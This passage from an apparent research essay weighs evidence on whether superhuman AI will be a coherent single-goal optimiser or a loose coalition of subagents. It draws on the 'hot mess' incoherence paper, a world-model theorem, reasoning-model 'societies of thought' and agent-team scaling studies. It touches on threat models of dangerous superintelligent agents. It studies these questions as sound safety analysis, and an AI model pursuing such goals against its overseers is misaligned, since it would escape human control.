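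The paper also argues that optimisers are a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems, so nobody should expect to get one without considerable effort. The critique replies that systems that write grammatical English are also a tiny fraction, yet developers regularly produce them because they train for it. Companies are putting considerable effort into building systems that stay on course through long tasks, and the growth of task horizons suggests that they are succeeding.

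The researchers accepted part of this criticism. They said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured, and that some of their writing overstated what it implies for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's last author, defended the method. He expects measured trends in different kinds of error to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He also thinks a system with very little bias would be much better to have. Another critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

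The study tests how well an ideal model predicts a system's behaviour, but only when the system fails. A forecaster who assumed the system had one mistaken goal would expect the same mistake each time, and would often be wrong on hard tasks. This is evidence against treating the tested systems as AIXI with a different reward, but it isn't evidence for coalitions, because random mistakes involve no bargaining. A coalition might also be very consistent if it settled its differences by agreement, though perhaps not if it chose a leader at random.

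The paper's remedy, averaging several answers, does support robustness. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If the third system in the fuel example averaged four estimates, its variance would fall from 100 to 25 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 50%. But more copies of the same system can't remove the bias. That requires an adviser with different biases. Averaging is also impractical for many actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo the first attempt and try again.

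#### Two meanings of coherence

The paper also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by incoherence. Those that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. This seems to contradict Yudkowsky, but a commenter on the critique thought the two sides meant different things by "coherent".

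The commenter defines relative coherence as how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements, and absolute coherence as the ability to combine many thoughts and actions in one task. Google probably has less relative coherence now than when it had fewer than ten employees, because its divisions duplicate work and miss chances to help each other. It can still carry out projects that ten people couldn't attempt.

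This distinction shows how a superhuman agent could fit premise 4 without being weak. Its parts might coordinate so poorly that it falls far short of AIXI's performance, and it could still outperform every person and company. The commenter considered such an agent just as dangerous, arguing that an ant colony is no safer next to a human who wastes most of his time.

### World models and inner debates

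Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals, each taking many steps, must have learned a model of its environment. They did this by showing how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent can send a ship through a canal 100 times and must choose whether to aim for at most *k* on-time arrivals or for more than *k*. If it wants to succeed, it will choose whichever it thinks is more likely. If its choice changes when *k* is near 80, we can infer that it expects about 80% of the trips to be on time.

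The extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often and handles longer goals. An agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no such model. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe its whole situation and can get from any situation to any other, so it doesn't cover environments with traps.

This supports the part of Wyeth's picture in which an agent has beliefs separate from any particular goal, since the same knowledge of the canal serves every goal that involves it. It is consistent with AIQI, the agent that performs well without modelling its environment, because AIQI learns to pursue a single reward rather than a range of goals. It is also compatible with coalitions, because the knowledge only has to show in the choices of the whole agent, and several subagents with different concepts could hold parts of it. The theorem doesn't show whether an agent has one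 goal of its own or many, because someone else supplies the goals.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for plurality inside a single system. It compares models that write out long chains of reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary language models. The reasoning models' text reads much more like a conversation, in which different voices ask questions, object, change perspective and reconcile their views. When the researchers strengthened an internal feature linked to conversational surprise, a model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle roughly doubled. Conversational habits also became more common in models rewarded only for accuracy.

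This resembles Ngo's subagent that can't fault a clever plan but expects it to fail. It also shows that pressure to perform can increase internal disagreement, which one might not expect from Wyeth's remark about gears. But the voices have no wealth, votes or separate rewards. Training rewards the whole transcript for its final answer, so no voice gains by winning the argument. The finding therefore supports using several perspectives in one decision, in line with the recommendation in premise 3, but doesn't show that they need rival interests.

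### Mixtures of experts and teams of agents

Wyeth's remark that mixture-of-experts models don't seem to be worth their cost was already doubtful in early 2025. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network, but uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text, which makes it much cheaper to run than if it used them all. But the experts have no aims of their own, so the design's success is evidence only about how networks divide up computation.

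Teams of separate AI agents allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can give a team and a single agent the same task and the same budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) made this comparison across 180 combinations of language models, tasks and ways of organising a team. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into independent parts, a team with a coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

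These results concern performance, and they don't favour either picture in general. A team that divides its labour has to communicate, and this overhead is greatest when one mind needs to keep the whole plan in view, as in the forty-step scheme. Unchecked mistakes also spread through a team, and teams with a coordinator who reviewed the agents' work contained them much better than teams whose agents worked independently.

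The study's most relevant finding for premise 4 is that teams helped less as the single agent improved. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task's problems, adding others tended to help little or do harm. If that held for the subagents of a superhuman system, the advantage of a coalition would shrink well before planning became perfect. But the teams' members worked towards one goal and had mostly similar training, so they had little to offer each other except extra labour. Nobody has yet run the same comparison with agents whose concepts differ as much as those of the father's timetable and pushchair subagents.
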